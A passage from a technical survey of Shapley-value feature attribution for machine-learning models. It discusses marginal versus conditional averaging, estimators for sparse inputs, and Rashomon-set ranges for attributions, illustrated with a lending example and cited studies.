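A smaller simulation shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome was the first feature plus noise. The second feature had no effect on the outcome but had a correlation of 0.9 with the first, so almost all rows lay near a diagonal, leaving two corners empty. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which divides the inputs into rectangles and predicts the average outcome of the training rows in each rectangle. A rectangle that covers the corner with a high first feature and a low second one must extend to the diagonal to contain any rows. In some trees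 it contains rows where both features are high, and in others rows where both are low. The forest averages the two, so its prediction in the corner depends on the second feature although the outcome does not. Shuffling the second feature moves rows into the corners and makes that feature look important.

The neural networks failed differently. When Hooker and Mentch trained 100 of them on samples from the same distribution, their predictions varied much more away from the diagonal than near it. A marginal average over such inputs therefore depends partly on the particular training run. The linear models did well because the true relationship was linear, so they extrapolated correctly into the corners. If it had not been linear, they could have extrapolated wrongly while their predictions still varied little between training runs.

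Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the ten-feature simulation and got a different result for networks. Shuffling exaggerated the importance of the correlated features in forests, but in networks their importance stayed close to its value for independent features. The networks predicted new data about as well as the linear models did, with an error close to the noise. So flexible models do not always go wrong in regions without training data, but accuracy on ordinary data does not guarantee that they will extrapolate well.

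Borgonovo and colleagues propose three ways to keep the new inputs near the data:

- The first converts each feature to a normal scale, predicts it from the other features, shuffles only the prediction errors and converts the results back.
- The second makes the same conversion and then generates "knockoffs", artificial copies designed to preserve the relationships among the features.
- The third moves a feature only to the edges of the small interval that already contains it.

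The first two came close to the correct values for linear models and networks, but varied more for forests. Both have a theoretical guarantee if the features have a Gaussian copula, meaning the features are jointly normal after the conversion. The third did poorly. One index based on it was far from the correct values, and another gave the correlated features the same importance as independent ones.

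Restricting the shuffling also changes what is measured. With the true function in place of a fitted model, the restricted importance of each of the first two features is 0.167 when they are independent and 0.033 when their correlation is 0.9. The lower figure reflects what one feature adds when the other is known. Unrestricted shuffling of the true function would still give 0.167, which is the correct figure for the effect of changing inputs freely. All three proposals also rank features over a whole data set, so they don't give attributions for a single applicant.

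The same researchers show how far a marginal explanation of one prediction can go wrong. They fitted a linear regression with pairwise interactions to 506 Boston housing records. The regression predicted new data better than their neural network or random forest. For one house, it predicted a value of 6.0, compared with an average of 22.5, but the attribution to the property-tax feature was 448. The calculation used predictions as low as −1,000. Extrapolation had little overall effect on their analyses of the other two models.

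### Weighting predictions by density

Yeh and colleagues reduce the influence of rare inputs by multiplying each prediction by the density p at that input:

v(S) = f(x_S, x′_U) · p(x_S, x′_U).

They prove that this is the only value function that meets their conditions, including robustness to changes in regions of low density. In their Census experiment, altering the model lowered the density-weighted score for sex only slightly.

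Taufiq and colleagues object that the scores explain the product f·p and not f. Suppose two features are independent and standard normal, and f = exp(x₁²/2). The density p is proportional to exp(−x₁²/2 − x₂²/2), so multiplying it by f cancels x₁. Feature 1 therefore receives a score of zero, although it is the only feature f depends on.

This f is an extreme case, because its average over the population is infinite. Replacing the exponent with x₁²/4 makes the average finite, but the scores still point in the wrong direction, because f rises while f·p falls as x₁ moves away from zero.

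The lending example shows the same reversal without extreme values. When the borrower being explained is a student homeowner and the reference case is neither a student nor a homeowner, the products are 0.601 for the reference case, 0.398 for students without a home, 0.0995 for other homeowners and 0.0015 for student homeowners. Being a student scores −0.15 because students are less common than other borrowers, even though being a student adds a month to the predicted delay whether or not the borrower owns a home. Being a student would score −0.30 even if the model predicted one month for everybody.

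If the prediction for student homeowners rises from 1.5 to 2.5 months, both scores change by only 0.0005. The applicant's prediction would be much worse, but the explanation would be practically the same. The method limits the effect of loosely determined predictions by giving them almost no weight, which makes it unsuitable for explaining one of them.

An image experiment by Yeh and colleagues fits this criticism. They removed the highest-scoring pixels from 50 images and used the area under the curve to measure how fast the model's output fell, where lower is better. For f·p, the density-weighted scores did best, at 0.207, against 0.27 for baseline averages and 0.348 for conditional ones. For f itself, baseline averages did best, at 0.504, against 0.549 for the density-weighted scores.

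### Averaging within a dense region

ManifoldShap, the alternative that Taufiq and colleagues propose, keeps the idea of setting feature values but averages only over a chosen region Z:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z].

An explanation can average over only the inputs in a chosen set Z, such as all inputs above a certain density. Under the same causal assumptions that lead to marginal averages, one fills in the unknown features from the population, discards any resulting inputs outside Z and averages the model's output over the rest. Taufiq and colleagues prove that, among the averages that ignore the model's behaviour outside Z, this one uses a distribution as close as possible to the one that setting the features would produce.

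Suppose the lender leaves student homeowners out of Z. For a student without a home, the attributions are 0.85 months for being a student and 0.05 for not owning a home, compared with 0.80 and 0.10 under marginal averages. Changing the prediction for student homeowners no longer affects the new attributions.

But the definition requires the explained input to lie inside Z, so the lender cannot use this region to explain a student homeowner's prediction. If the lender adds student homeowners to Z, the region contains all four cells, ManifoldShap becomes the marginal average again, and ordinary applicants lose their protection. Using a different region for each applicant avoids this, but their attributions can no longer be compared.

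Restricting the region also brings back some of the dependence between features. In the simulation by Taufiq and colleagues where only the first of two correlated features matters, ManifoldShap ranked the irrelevant one higher in 4 per cent of cases, compared with more than 30 per cent for conditional averages. After the researchers altered the model outside the dense region, ManifoldShap's figure rose to about 10 per cent, still the lowest of the methods they compared. An unused feature is certain to receive zero only if Z is a box, with a separate range for each feature, and the dense region of correlated features rarely has that shape.

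Their experiments on two crime data sets are less convincing. The researchers built models that relied on race inside an estimated region and on invented features outside it. ManifoldShap ranked race first in most cases and never put an invented feature first. But it averaged over the same region the researchers had used to build the models. An auditor would have to estimate the boundary without knowing where the model's behaviour changes.

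### Using only observed rows

Cohort Shapley, which Mase and colleagues introduced, uses only observed rows, so it doesn't fill in features. Its value function averages the model's predictions over the rows that are similar to the explained case on every feature in S. Similar can mean equal for yes/no features, or within an amount that a specialist chooses for income. With exact matching, this is the conditional average in the observed data, so the lender's conditional attributions stay the same.

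The method needs only a list of cases and their predictions, so Mase and colleagues could apply it to COMPAS, a proprietary score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, without access to the model. They estimated the importance of race even though race was not an input. Such an estimate is useful in an audit for indirect discrimination, but the objection about unused features applies here too.

At a rare input, the group of similar rows may shrink to the explained case alone. Mase and colleagues accept that averages over very few rows can be poorly determined, but argue that they are much better than predictions for extreme or impossible inputs. This is reasonable when a few similar borrowers remain. When only the applicant remains, the average is just f(x). The applicant's presence among the observed rows shows that the combination of inputs is possible, but the method does not require the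 applicant to be in the training data, so there may be no training outcome that constrains the prediction there.

A broader definition of similarity reduces the dependence on f(x). If 50 borrowers count as similar to the applicant on all features, changing only the applicant's prediction changes the total to be explained by about a fiftieth of that amount. The attributions then explain the average prediction for that group, and the applicant should be told so.

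### Purpose and kind of rarity

Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between conditional and marginal averages depends on the application. They recommend marginal averages for explaining a loan decision, because the applicant wants to know how the bank's model works, but prefer conditional averages for scientific discovery. Using the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes. They fitted a Lasso, a linear model that tends to select a few features from each correlated group. Ranking the genes by conditional attribution recovered more of the 40 than ranking them by marginal attribution.

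Part of that advantage arose because the Lasso tends to drop correlated genes. When the researchers used an Elastic Net, which tends to keep correlated genes together, marginal attributions also spread credit among them. The experiment concerns rankings over many patients, so it doesn't show that either average is reliable for one unusual patient.

The explanation's purpose is still the right place to start, but the data must also support the averages needed for that purpose. The table gives a reasonable choice for each kind of rare input.

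| Rare input | To learn what the features reveal about the prediction | To learn how the model responds to changed values |
|---|---|---|
| Rare value, such as a salary in Swiss francs | Conditional average or Cohort Shapley, with the number of matching rows stated for every set that includes currency | Baseline that differs from the applicant only in currency |
| Rare combination, such as a student who owns a home | Conditional average, which has 2,000 rows behind it when one feature is known and ten when both are | Baseline that creates only common combinations, such as a borrower who is neither |
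| Outside the support, such as a 17-year-old | No conditional average exists once age is known; a group that includes 18-year-olds requires an assumption that they are comparable | Baseline that differs only in age, as a description of the program and not of past borrowers |

The baselines for currency and age attribute the whole difference to one feature, so they address a narrower question than a full set of attributions does.

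Any explanation of f itself includes the prediction f(x), whichever inputs it averages over. If the data leave f(x) uncertain by a month, averaging over different inputs only changes how the explanation divides that month of uncertainty among the features.

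## Estimating a conditional mean from few matching cases

A conditional average is defined over the whole distribution of borrowers, but a lender has only a sample. Its estimate is therefore uncertain for two reasons, and reducing each uncertainty requires different data. First, the lender may be averaging a fixed model f over too few matching cases. Second, f itself may be loose, meaning that its predictions could change while the training loss stayed almost the same.

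Three of the 10,000 borrowers have salaries in Swiss francs. The model's predictions have a standard deviation of 0.49 months over all borrowers. If they vary as much among borrowers paid in francs, an average over three of them has a standard error of 0.49/√3 = 0.28 months. Computing f requires only a borrower's features, so the lender can add recent loans whose outcomes it doesn't know yet. Adding 90,000 of these would bring the number of borrowers paid in francs to about 30 and reduce the standard error to 0.09 months. It wouldn't change the looseness of f, because only three borrowers paid in francs would have known outcomes. A model class that can shift its predictions for all such borrowers together could still move v(currency) by 0.62/√3 = 0.36 months in either direction before those three outcomes ruled the change out.

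The extra cases must come from the same population. Declined applications come from a different one, so adding them would change the average that the lender is trying to estimate. For a student homeowner with both features known, v equals f(x), so there is no averaging error. The range of ±0.20 months comes entirely from how much f(x) can vary while remaining consistent with the ten outcomes.

Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, split the averaging error further. If v̂ₙ is the estimate from n inputs and v̂∞ is its limit as n grows, then

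v̂ₙ − v = (v̂ₙ − v̂∞) + (v̂∞ − v).

The first bracket is the error from having too few inputs, and the second is the error from the estimator's assumptions. An estimator that also uses cases that don't match usually reduces the first error but may increase the second.

### Exact matching and similarity windows

Exact matching averages the model's predictions over the rows that agree with x on S. This is enough when the features are yes/no and there are plenty of rows, but it can fail completely with continuous features. Sundararajan and Najmi observed that if no other row shares any of the M feature values of x, whichever feature becomes known first is credited with the whole difference f(x) − v(∅), and averaging over orders gives each feature (f(x) − v(∅))/M.

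An example from Yeh and colleagues shows how wrong exact matching can be. The model is f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, the three features are independent standard normals, and the explained input is (3, −3, 10). The output is 60, and the correct conditional attributions are 30, 30 and 0. Exact matching gives 20 to each feature, including x₃, which the model doesn't use. More rows would not help, since a continuous feature practically never takes the same value twice.

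Using data on 442 diabetes patients, Sundararajan and Najmi counted a patient as a match if each known feature was within 0.1 standard deviations of its value for the patient whose prediction was being explained. In a second version, they used 0.2 standard deviations. The attributions changed with the width of this similarity window, and the researchers found no clear rule for choosing it.

A rough count shows why. If the features were independent and normally distributed, a patient with average values would have the following number of matches:

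| Known features | Matches within 0.1 standard deviations | Matches within 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 70 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 11 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.3 |

Real features are correlated, so there are more matches than this, but patients with unusual values have fewer. Of the 1,024 sets that ten features form, 968 contain three or more. With the narrow window, most values of v(S) would therefore equal f(x), and the attributions would depend almost entirely on which one or two features came first.

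### Kernel weights

In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) replace the window's sharp cutoff with weights that decrease gradually with distance. Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) describe the procedure in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. It measures the distance D from x to each row on the known features, allowing for their correlations, and gives the row a weight of exp(−D²/2σ²), where σ is the bandwidth. It then takes the rows with the largest weights, combines their unknown features with the known features of x, and computes a weighted average of the model's outputs. This assumes that borrowers with similar known features also have similar unknown ones.

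The effective number of matches is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², where wᵢ is the weight of row i. It equals k if k rows have equal weight and the rest have none, and it is close to one if a single row dominates. With 10,000 normally distributed incomes and a bandwidth of 0.1 standard deviations, the effective number is about 1,400 at the mean, 196 at two standard deviations above the mean, and 17 at three. At four, there are usually no rows nearby.

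A wider bandwidth raises the number of effective matches but brings in less similar cases. For an income three standard deviations above the mean, a bandwidth of 0.5 gives 245 effective matches, but their weighted average income is only 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. Most cases near a rare value lie on the side where data are plentiful, so the estimate partly reflects more typical incomes.

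In the three-feature example, kernel weights with a bandwidth of one give the unused third feature 30 and the other two 15 each, which is worse than exact matching. Once x₃ = 10 is known, the outlier has nearly all the weight. Yeh and colleagues sampled from a density built with such kernels and report that the third feature's relative importance fell to nearly zero with more than 10,000 rows. But by the formula, 100,000 ordinary rows together would have about a millionth of the outlier's weight. So if the outlier was among the rows, the larger sample alone cannot explain the improvement.

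### Formulas for an assumed distribution

A parametric method assumes a distribution for the features and estimates its parameters from all rows. If the features are jointly normal with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the unknown features U, given the known ones, are also normal, with

- mean μ_U + Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹ (x_S − μ_S),
- covariance Σ_UU − Σ_US Σ_SS⁻¹ Σ_SU.

The lender can draw samples from this distribution, add the known values and average f over the results.

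Suppose income and savings, both standardised, have a correlation of 0.8, and an applicant's income is three standard deviations above the mean. At that income, the formula gives savings a mean of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. If the model's predicted delay in months is 1.1 − 0.2 × savings, then v(income) = 1.1 − 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.62.

The formula assumes that savings rise with income at the same rate at every income level. Suppose they actually level off at 1.6 once income is more than two standard deviations above the mean. Only 2.3 per cent of borrowers earn more than that, so the fitted slope falls only from 0.80 to 0.78. The table shows the expected estimate, from 10,000 rows, of average savings at an income three standard deviations above the mean.

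| Estimator | Savings keep rising (truth 2.40) | Savings level off (truth 1.60) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 2.40 | 2.34 | 0.02 |
| Kernel, bandwidth 0.1 | 2.38 | 1.60 | 0.15 |
| Kernel, bandwidth 0.5 | 1.92 | 1.56 | 0.04 |
| Whole population | 0.00 | −0.01 | 0.01 |

The normal formula is by far the best of these if its assumption holds. If savings level off, its estimate is off by 0.74. Its standard error is only 0.02 and doesn't reflect this, because nearly all the rows used to calculate it have ordinary incomes. The resulting v(income) would be 0.63 months instead of 0.78.

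A Gaussian copula converts each feature to a normal scale by its rank, applies the normal formula, and converts the samples back. This handles skewed features such as raw income, but the features must still be jointly normal after the conversion. In this example it would make nearly the same mistake.

The popular method Kernel SHAP uses the estimate in the last row of the table. It is meant to estimate the conditional average but, as Aas and colleagues explain, it treats the known and unknown features as independent. It therefore computes a marginal average. Zhao and colleagues trained a classifier to tell real inputs from artificial ones, and it flagged as artificial 54 per cent of the mixed inputs from marginal averaging on a bike-rental data set and 45 per cent on the Census data.

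### Trees and generative models

A conditional tree divides the known features into boxes, splitting a box only when a statistical test finds that the unknown features differ between its parts. The estimate is the average of f over the rows in the same box as x. This works with yes/no features and adapts to the data, but it assumes that all rows in a box are comparable. If each box must hold at least 20 rows, the three borrowers paid in francs end up in a box with borrowers paid in other currencies, and knowing the currency may then not change the estimate.

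Tree SHAP, a fast method for tree-based models, reuses the model's splits. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a tree that splits at 10 replaces the condition "equal to 8" with "below 10". The model's splits serve to predict the outcome, so they may not separate borrowers whose unknown features differ. Frye and colleagues tested the method on a random forest that predicted LSD use from ten yes/no features, where they could compute conditional averages by matching. Tree SHAP's attributions roughly followed the marginal ones rather than the conditional ones.

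Generative models learn to produce plausible values for the unknown features. Frye and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress an input into a short code and reconstruct it. They train a second encoder to infer the code from the known features alone. They then draw codes from this encoder, reconstruct a full input from each, and average f over those inputs. The autoencoder doesn't depend on f, so the lender could reuse it to explain several predictive models. But at a rare x_S, its samples reflect whatever the networks learned from more common inputs.

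The samples may not keep the known values. Yeh and colleagues trained this kind of model on small photographs and found that it changed parts of the picture it was given, such as the colour of a truck or a dog's ear. An average over those samples conditions on something other than x_S. Putting the known values back would restore the condition, but could create the implausible combinations the method is meant to avoid.

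### Surrogate models

A surrogate model g learns v(S) directly, without an estimate of the feature distribution. Training hides a random set of features in each row and adjusts g to predict f(x) from the rest under squared loss. The g(x_S) that minimizes the expected loss is v(S). One network can cover all sets S if a special value marks the hidden features. The alternative is to fit a separate regression for each set, or about a million regressions for 20 features.

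A flexible surrogate g has the same weakness as the model it explains. For a given S and x_S, g(x_S) affects the training loss only through the k_S rows that match x on S. The loss over those rows is smallest when g(x_S) equals the model's average prediction on them, which is the exact-matching estimate. Yeh and colleagues prove this in general, so a surrogate trained to its exact optimum would also reproduce the equal attributions.

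The price of a change is even lower than for the original model. If training draws the set S with probability π(S), moving g(x_S) by δ from that optimum raises the surrogate's loss by

π(S) (k_S/n) δ².

With currency, student status and home ownership as features and all eight sets equally likely, changing the value for a salary in francs by one month adds ⅛ × 3/10,000, or about 0.00004, to the training loss. With 20 features, each set has a probability of about one in a million, so the same change adds only about 0.0000002 even with 1,990 matching rows. The main constraint on the surrogate's values is that one network must use the same weights for all sets and inputs.

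The best reply to the theorem is that practical surrogates may not reach the optimum, because they have limited size, penalties on their weights and training that stops early. Yeh and colleagues concede that a strongly regularised surrogate may not converge to exact matching. Regularisation makes it average over similar inputs, much as a kernel does, but without an explicit bandwidth. In their three-feature example, even with 100,000 rows, the surrogate still gave the unused feature more credit than the others. That surrogate was a nearest-neighbour regression with a Gaussian kernel, so the result doesn't show how a well-regularised neural network would behave.

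Richman and Wüthrich (2023), in *Conditional Expectation Network for SHAP*, regularise the surrogate with the two cases that require no estimation of a conditional distribution, all features known and none known. They use three copies of the training inputs:

- The first copy shows all features, and the target is f(x).
- The second hides all features, and the target is the average prediction.
- The third hides each feature with probability one half, and the target is f(x).

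The surrogate starts from the weights of the original network. Each hidden feature is set to its value in a typical row whose prediction is within 0.1 per cent of the average, so the same input can represent both that row and a row with every feature hidden.

They tested this on about 678,000 French motor insurance policies. On new policies, the original network had a loss of 0.23849, and the surrogate with all features visible had a loss of 0.23847. With all features hidden, the surrogate's loss was 0.25446, against 0.25445 for predicting the average. The surrogate is therefore well calibrated on average at both extremes. The test is limited because ignoring every feature raises the loss by only 6.7 per cent, and predictions for a few unusual policies could be far off with little effect on the loss. It also doesn't check the sets between the extremes, where only some features are visible,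 and these are the only sets for which the lender needs an estimate.

A newer option is a tabular foundation model, which has been trained on many other tables and takes the lender's rows as context. Olsen and Christensen use such models for the regressions, so they don't have to train a new model for each set S. Where the lender has few or no matching rows, the estimate depends on patterns the model learned from those other tables.

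### Comparative accuracy

Olsen and colleagues made the broadest comparison, testing six classes of method on simulated and real data. Parametric methods were generally the most accurate when their assumed distribution was correct or nearly so. When the distribution was unknown, the best choices were generative models and regressions similar in form to the predictive model. Regressions took longer to train than sampling methods but then produced explanations faster. This ranking is a good starting point for ordinary inputs, but it is less useful in the tail, where a distribution that fits most of the data well can still be badly wrong, as the savings example shows.

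Frye and colleagues measured how often the independence assumption leads to wrong explanations at unusual inputs. They simulated 10,000 cases with 20 features each. One per cent of the cases were outliers, whose first five features broke the usual correlations. An outlier-detection model classified every case correctly. The researchers counted an explanation as wrong if those five features didn't receive the five largest attributions. Marginal averages gave wrong explanations in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and two thirds at the highest. Conditional averages did much better at every noise level, but the researchers computed them from the true distribution, so the experiment doesn't show how well an estimate from few matching cases would perform.

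Zhao and colleagues tested a fitted surrogate separately at sparse inputs, which the other comparisons here do not do on real data. They added a pure noise feature to the bike-rental and Census data. Its values came from a normal distribution centred on 0 for 99.9 per cent of rows and on 10 for the rest, which is about 15 training rows in one data set and 33 in the other. The correct attribution to this feature is always zero, but the surrogate gave it high importance in predictions where its value was near 10. More training data of the same kind would add only one such row for every thousand.

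They also compared explanations from smaller samples with those from the full training data. Marginal attributions stabilized at about 1,000 rows. On the Census data, the surrogate's attributions were still much less stable than the others at 10,000 rows. These comparisons measure stability, which doesn't guarantee accuracy, because marginal averages can settle quickly on the wrong conditional value.

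The true v(S) is unknown on real data, which Chen, Covert and colleagues call a major obstacle to checking these methods in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022). Estimators can still be compared on held-out rows. The expected squared error of an estimate v̂, like the model's own squared error, is (v̂ − v)² plus a scatter that no estimator can reduce, so the estimator with the lowest squared error on enough held-out rows is closest to v. The lender should compute this error separately for rows with few matches. For example, when savings level off, the normal formula's squared error is less than 1 per cent higher than that of the true conditional mean over all borrowers, but more than twice as high among the 62 in 10,000 whose income is more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean.

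*shapr* (2025) describes an R package, with a Python version, that offers many of these estimators and detects when its calculation has converged. Convergence means further computing would change the attributions little, but it doesn't show that there were enough matching rows. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that the package gives no confidence intervals with established coverage for its conditional results. That paper provides intervals for a feature's importance over a whole population, but they don't apply to the attributions for one applicant.

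### Signs of failure

Near-equal attributions are the easiest warning sign to check. If most of them are close to (f(x) − v(∅))/M, the lender should count the rows that match the applicant on each feature alone. If the applicant's own row is the only match, the attributions reflect the lack of data and give no information about the features. Unequal attributions can be just as wrong, as the kernel weights in the three-feature example showed, so the effective number of matches for each S is worth reporting in any case.

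The estimate should also change little when the window or bandwidth changes. In the income example where savings keep rising, widening the bandwidth from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers estimated savings from 2.38 to 1.92, a drop of about three standard errors of the estimate at 0.1. A steady move towards the population average as the window widens suggests that distant rows are biasing the result. If the result jumps erratically between narrow windows, that suggests it depends on only a few rows.

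Comparing estimators that make different assumptions is even more informative. When savings level off, the normal formula gives 2.34 and the narrow kernel 1.60, a gap of five standard errors. In that case, the kernel's seventeen effective matches are better evidence than the formula's line, which is fitted mainly to ordinary incomes. Agreement is weaker evidence if the estimators share a weakness. For example, if an applicant is in the data and no other row resembles theirs, exact matching, a narrow kernel and a very flexible surrogate all return f(x) for every non-empty set. Agreement also does not show whether f itself is loose, because all the estimators average outputs of the same model.

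## Measuring, narrowing and reporting the range of explanations

To find out how loosely the training data determine f itself, the lender has to compare it with the near-best models, those in its class whose training loss is within ε of the lowest. These models are usually called the Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's 1950 film, in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same event. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, use the set to find the most and the least that an accurate model can rely on a feature. They note that the same approach works for any number computed from a model, including its prediction for one person. An attribution is also such a number, and its range runs from its lowest to its highest value among the near-best models.

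### A formula for the half-width

Each v(S) is a weighted average of predictions, and an attribution adds and subtracts such averages. It can therefore be written as

φ = Σ w(z) f(z),

where the sum runs over all inputs z. The weights depend on the explained input, the kind of average and the distribution of the features, but not on the model.

Suppose the class has one free number per input, and let p(z) be the share of training rows with features z. The best model predicts the average outcome at each input. Moving each prediction by h(z) raises the training loss by Σ p(z)h(z)² and changes the attribution by Σ w(z)h(z). The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits this change:

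|Σ w h| = |Σ (w/√p)(√p h)| ≤ √(Σ w²/p) · √(Σ p h²).

If the loss may rise by at most ε, the last factor is at most √ε, so the half-width of the attribution's range is

√(ε Σ w(z)²/p(z)).

A model reaches this limit when h(z) is proportional to w(z)/p(z), so it changes most at inputs with a high weight in the explanation and few rows. For a single prediction, the only nonzero weight is 1, at x, and the formula reduces to √(εn/k). An input with a nonzero weight and no rows makes the half-width infinite. Only the explained input can cause this under conditional averages, but any mixed input can under marginal averages.

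The table applies the formula to the attribution to being a student. The last row uses the tolerance based on sampling noise, 0.0000384.

| | Share of loans | Student homeowner, conditional | Student without a home, conditional | Student without a home, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on student homeowners | 0.001 | 0.4995 | 0.0020 | 0.0995 |
| Weight on students without a home | 0.199 | 0.3980 | 0.7736 | 0.7005 |
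| Weight on other homeowners | 0.199 | −0.5970 | −0.0995 | −0.0995 |
| Weight on everyone else | 0.601 | −0.3005 | −0.6761 | −0.7005 |
| Σ w²/p | | 252.2 | 3.82 | 13.23 |
| Half-width at ε = 0.001 (months) | | 0.50 | 0.062 | 0.115 |
| Half-width from sampling noise (months) | | 0.098 | 0.012 | 0.023 |

For the student homeowner, 249.5 of the 252.2 comes from the ten loans to student homeowners. Marginal averages give this borrower the same half-widths to two decimal places. For the student without a home, those ten loans contribute almost nothing under conditional averages but 9.9 of the 13.2 under marginal ones. At ε = 0.001, the near-best model with the highest marginal attribution predicts 0.87 months more than the best model for student homeowners, but only 0.03 months more for the applicant.

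These half-widths measure only how much the training data leave f undetermined. The formula treats the shares p(z) as known, so the half-widths don't include the error from averaging over too few rows.

### Linear classes and statements that all near-best models share

*Partial Order in Chaos* (Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues, 2021) gives the corresponding formula for least squares in a linear class. If the model is a weighted sum of fixed functions with coefficients ω, an attribution is a weighted sum aᵀω of those coefficients. The attribution's half-width is √(ε aᵀM⁻¹a), where M is the matrix from the leverage formula. In the additive class, the half-width for the student homeowner is 0.072 months at ε = 0.001 and 0.014 months at the noise tolerance. These are about a seventh of the values in the table because the additive class assumes that the two effects add up.

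Laberge and colleagues use such ranges to decide which statements an explanation may contain. They report the sign of an attribution only if all near-best models agree on it. They call one feature more important than another only if its attribution is larger in absolute value in every near-best model. To check this, one computes the range of the difference between the two absolute values, because comparing their separate ranges can pair values from different models.

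With conditional averages, the student homeowner's attributions are 0.95 months for being a student and −0.55 for owning a home. The difference in size is 0.40, with a half-width of 1.00 at ε = 0.001 and 0.20 at the noise tolerance. Both signs hold at either tolerance, but only the stricter noise tolerance supports the statement that being a student matters more. For the student without a home, the marginal attribution to not owning one is 0.10 months, with a half-width of 0.101 at ε = 0.001, so its sign varies among near-best models. The conditional attribution is 0.08, with a half-width of 0.008.

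Laberge and colleagues require complete agreement, so one model among a thousand is enough to rule out a statement. They answer the objection that this is too strict by pointing out that the one model is still good by the chosen tolerance. They also need complete agreement for consistent rankings, because under a majority rule A could rank above B, B above C and C above A. Their defence depends on the tolerance, and they concede that nobody has a settled rule for choosing it. They chose theirs by plotting how many statements all the models still agree on as the tolerance rises.

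### Procedures for other models

For kernel regression with a penalty, Laberge and colleagues again find an ellipsoid of near-best models, now defined by the penalised loss. For random forests, they instead train M trees, compute the attribution for each, and consider every forest made of at least m of them. The lowest attribution is the average of the m smallest tree attributions, and the highest is the average of the m largest. They choose m so that even a forest with the worst prediction on every row would stay within the tolerance. The resulting range lies within the full range and may be narrower, because it omits smaller forests that would also qualify and all trees grown under other settings.

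A constrained search finds the extreme predictions of other models directly. In *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification*, Watson-Daniels, Parkes and Ustun (2022) retrain a logistic regression for each person, requiring that person's predicted risk to reach a given target. They repeat this for eleven targets from 0.01 to 0.99 and keep the models whose loss stays within the tolerance. The lowest and highest predictions from these models give the person's viable prediction range. Because logistic regression has a convex loss, each search finds the best model that meets its constraint. The range can still be slightly too narrow, since the true limit may fall between two targets.

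For a neural network, a convenient version adds a made-up term to the training loss:

L(f) + μ (f(x) − t)²,

where t is a target for the prediction at x and μ is the weight of the term. If training finds the minimum of this sum, no other model with the same prediction at x has a lower training loss. With t = 2.5 and μ = 0.001, the prediction for student homeowners settles at 2.0 months and the training loss rises by 0.00025, in agreement with the price formula. Replacing f(x) with an attribution gives the range of the attribution, since it depends on f in the same linear way.

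Network training may stop short of the minimum, so failing to find a near-best model that makes a given prediction does not prove that none exists. Any near-best model that the search does find belongs in the range. Fisher and colleagues accept heuristic searches for this reason, but they call the exact calculation for neural networks an open problem.

Gaussian processes give a range from a single fit. They treat the unknown function as random, with a kernel κ(x, x′) that states in advance how strongly its values at two inputs vary together. After n labels with noise variance σ², the remaining variance at x is

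s²(x) = κ(x, x) − κₓᵀ(K + σ²I)⁻¹κₓ,

where K contains the kernel values between training inputs and κₓ those between x and the training inputs. This variance equals σ²/(n C_λ(x)), where C_λ is the penalised Christoffel function and λ = σ²/n. The interval f(x) ± 1.96 s(x) is therefore the range over near-best penalised models at the noise tolerance. For an attribution, the variance is Σ w(z)w(z′)s(z, z′), summed over pairs of inputs, where s(z, z′) is the remaining covariance.

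The interval is always finite, which can mislead at an input without data. Suppose the lender gives each of the four cells an independent unknown average with a prior standard deviation of one month. The interval is ±0.20 months with ten matching loans and ±1.96 with none. Halving the prior standard deviation leaves the first interval at about ±0.19 but halves the second to ±0.98, because with no matching loans the interval reflects only the lender's prior.

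### Why a handful of seeds gives too narrow a range

Retraining with new random seeds needs no special software, but it samples only the models that one training procedure prefers.

Even a random draw from the whole near-best set would seldom come near the extremes. In a linear class with P coefficients, a model drawn at random from the surface of the ellipsoid typically moves an attribution by only 1/√P of the half-width. With 100 coefficients, the typical move is a tenth of the half-width, and the largest among 1,000 random models is about a third. This matters for published ranges because researchers usually can't list every near-best model. *Practical Attribution Guidance for Rashomon Sets* (2024) explains that they instead sample some around a reference model.

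Resampling the loans before each fit is more informative, because it changes how much weight each label has. The average for the ten student homeowners then varies between fits with a standard error of about 0.1 months. The gap between the lowest and highest of these averages would be 0.23 months on average with five fits and 0.31 with ten, while the 95 per cent interval is 0.39 months wide. If only one loan matches, about 37 per cent of the resamples leave it out. If none match, resampling can only show how the rest of the data influence the prediction through the model's form.

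In an example from Laberge and colleagues, training with different random seeds gave a range of predictions that missed the true value. They trained five small neural networks on 1,000 simulated points with four features, then predicted the outcome at an input about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on each feature. The networks' test errors were between 0.47 and 0.62, small next to the outcome's standard deviation of 4.91. Their predictions ran from 9.05 to 10.05, but the true value was 10.36.

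Fisher and colleagues used a simulation in which a linear model was somewhat wrong to compare two ways of estimating how much the true function relied on each feature: a range over near-best models and 500 refits on resampled data. The intervals from near-best models were two to four times as wide as those from the refits. They kept their 95 per cent coverage up to a moderate degree of model error, at which the refit intervals began to lose theirs. Both fell short when the error was larger. Part of the extra width arose because the near-best intervals had to cover a whole range of reliance values, while the refit intervals had to cover only one.

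### Ranges in published studies

The broadest evidence on individual predictions comes from Watson-Daniels and colleagues, who studied logistic regressions on seven data sets from medicine, lending and criminal justice. They call a case ambiguous if some near-best model changes its predicted risk by at least a chosen amount. Their second measure, discrepancy, is the largest share of cases whose predicted risk a single near-best model changes by at least that amount. The table shows results for three of the data sets, with a tolerance of 1 per cent for near-best models and a threshold of 20 percentage points for the change in risk.

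| Predicted outcome | Ambiguous cases (%) | Most cases changed by one model (%) |
|---|---|---|
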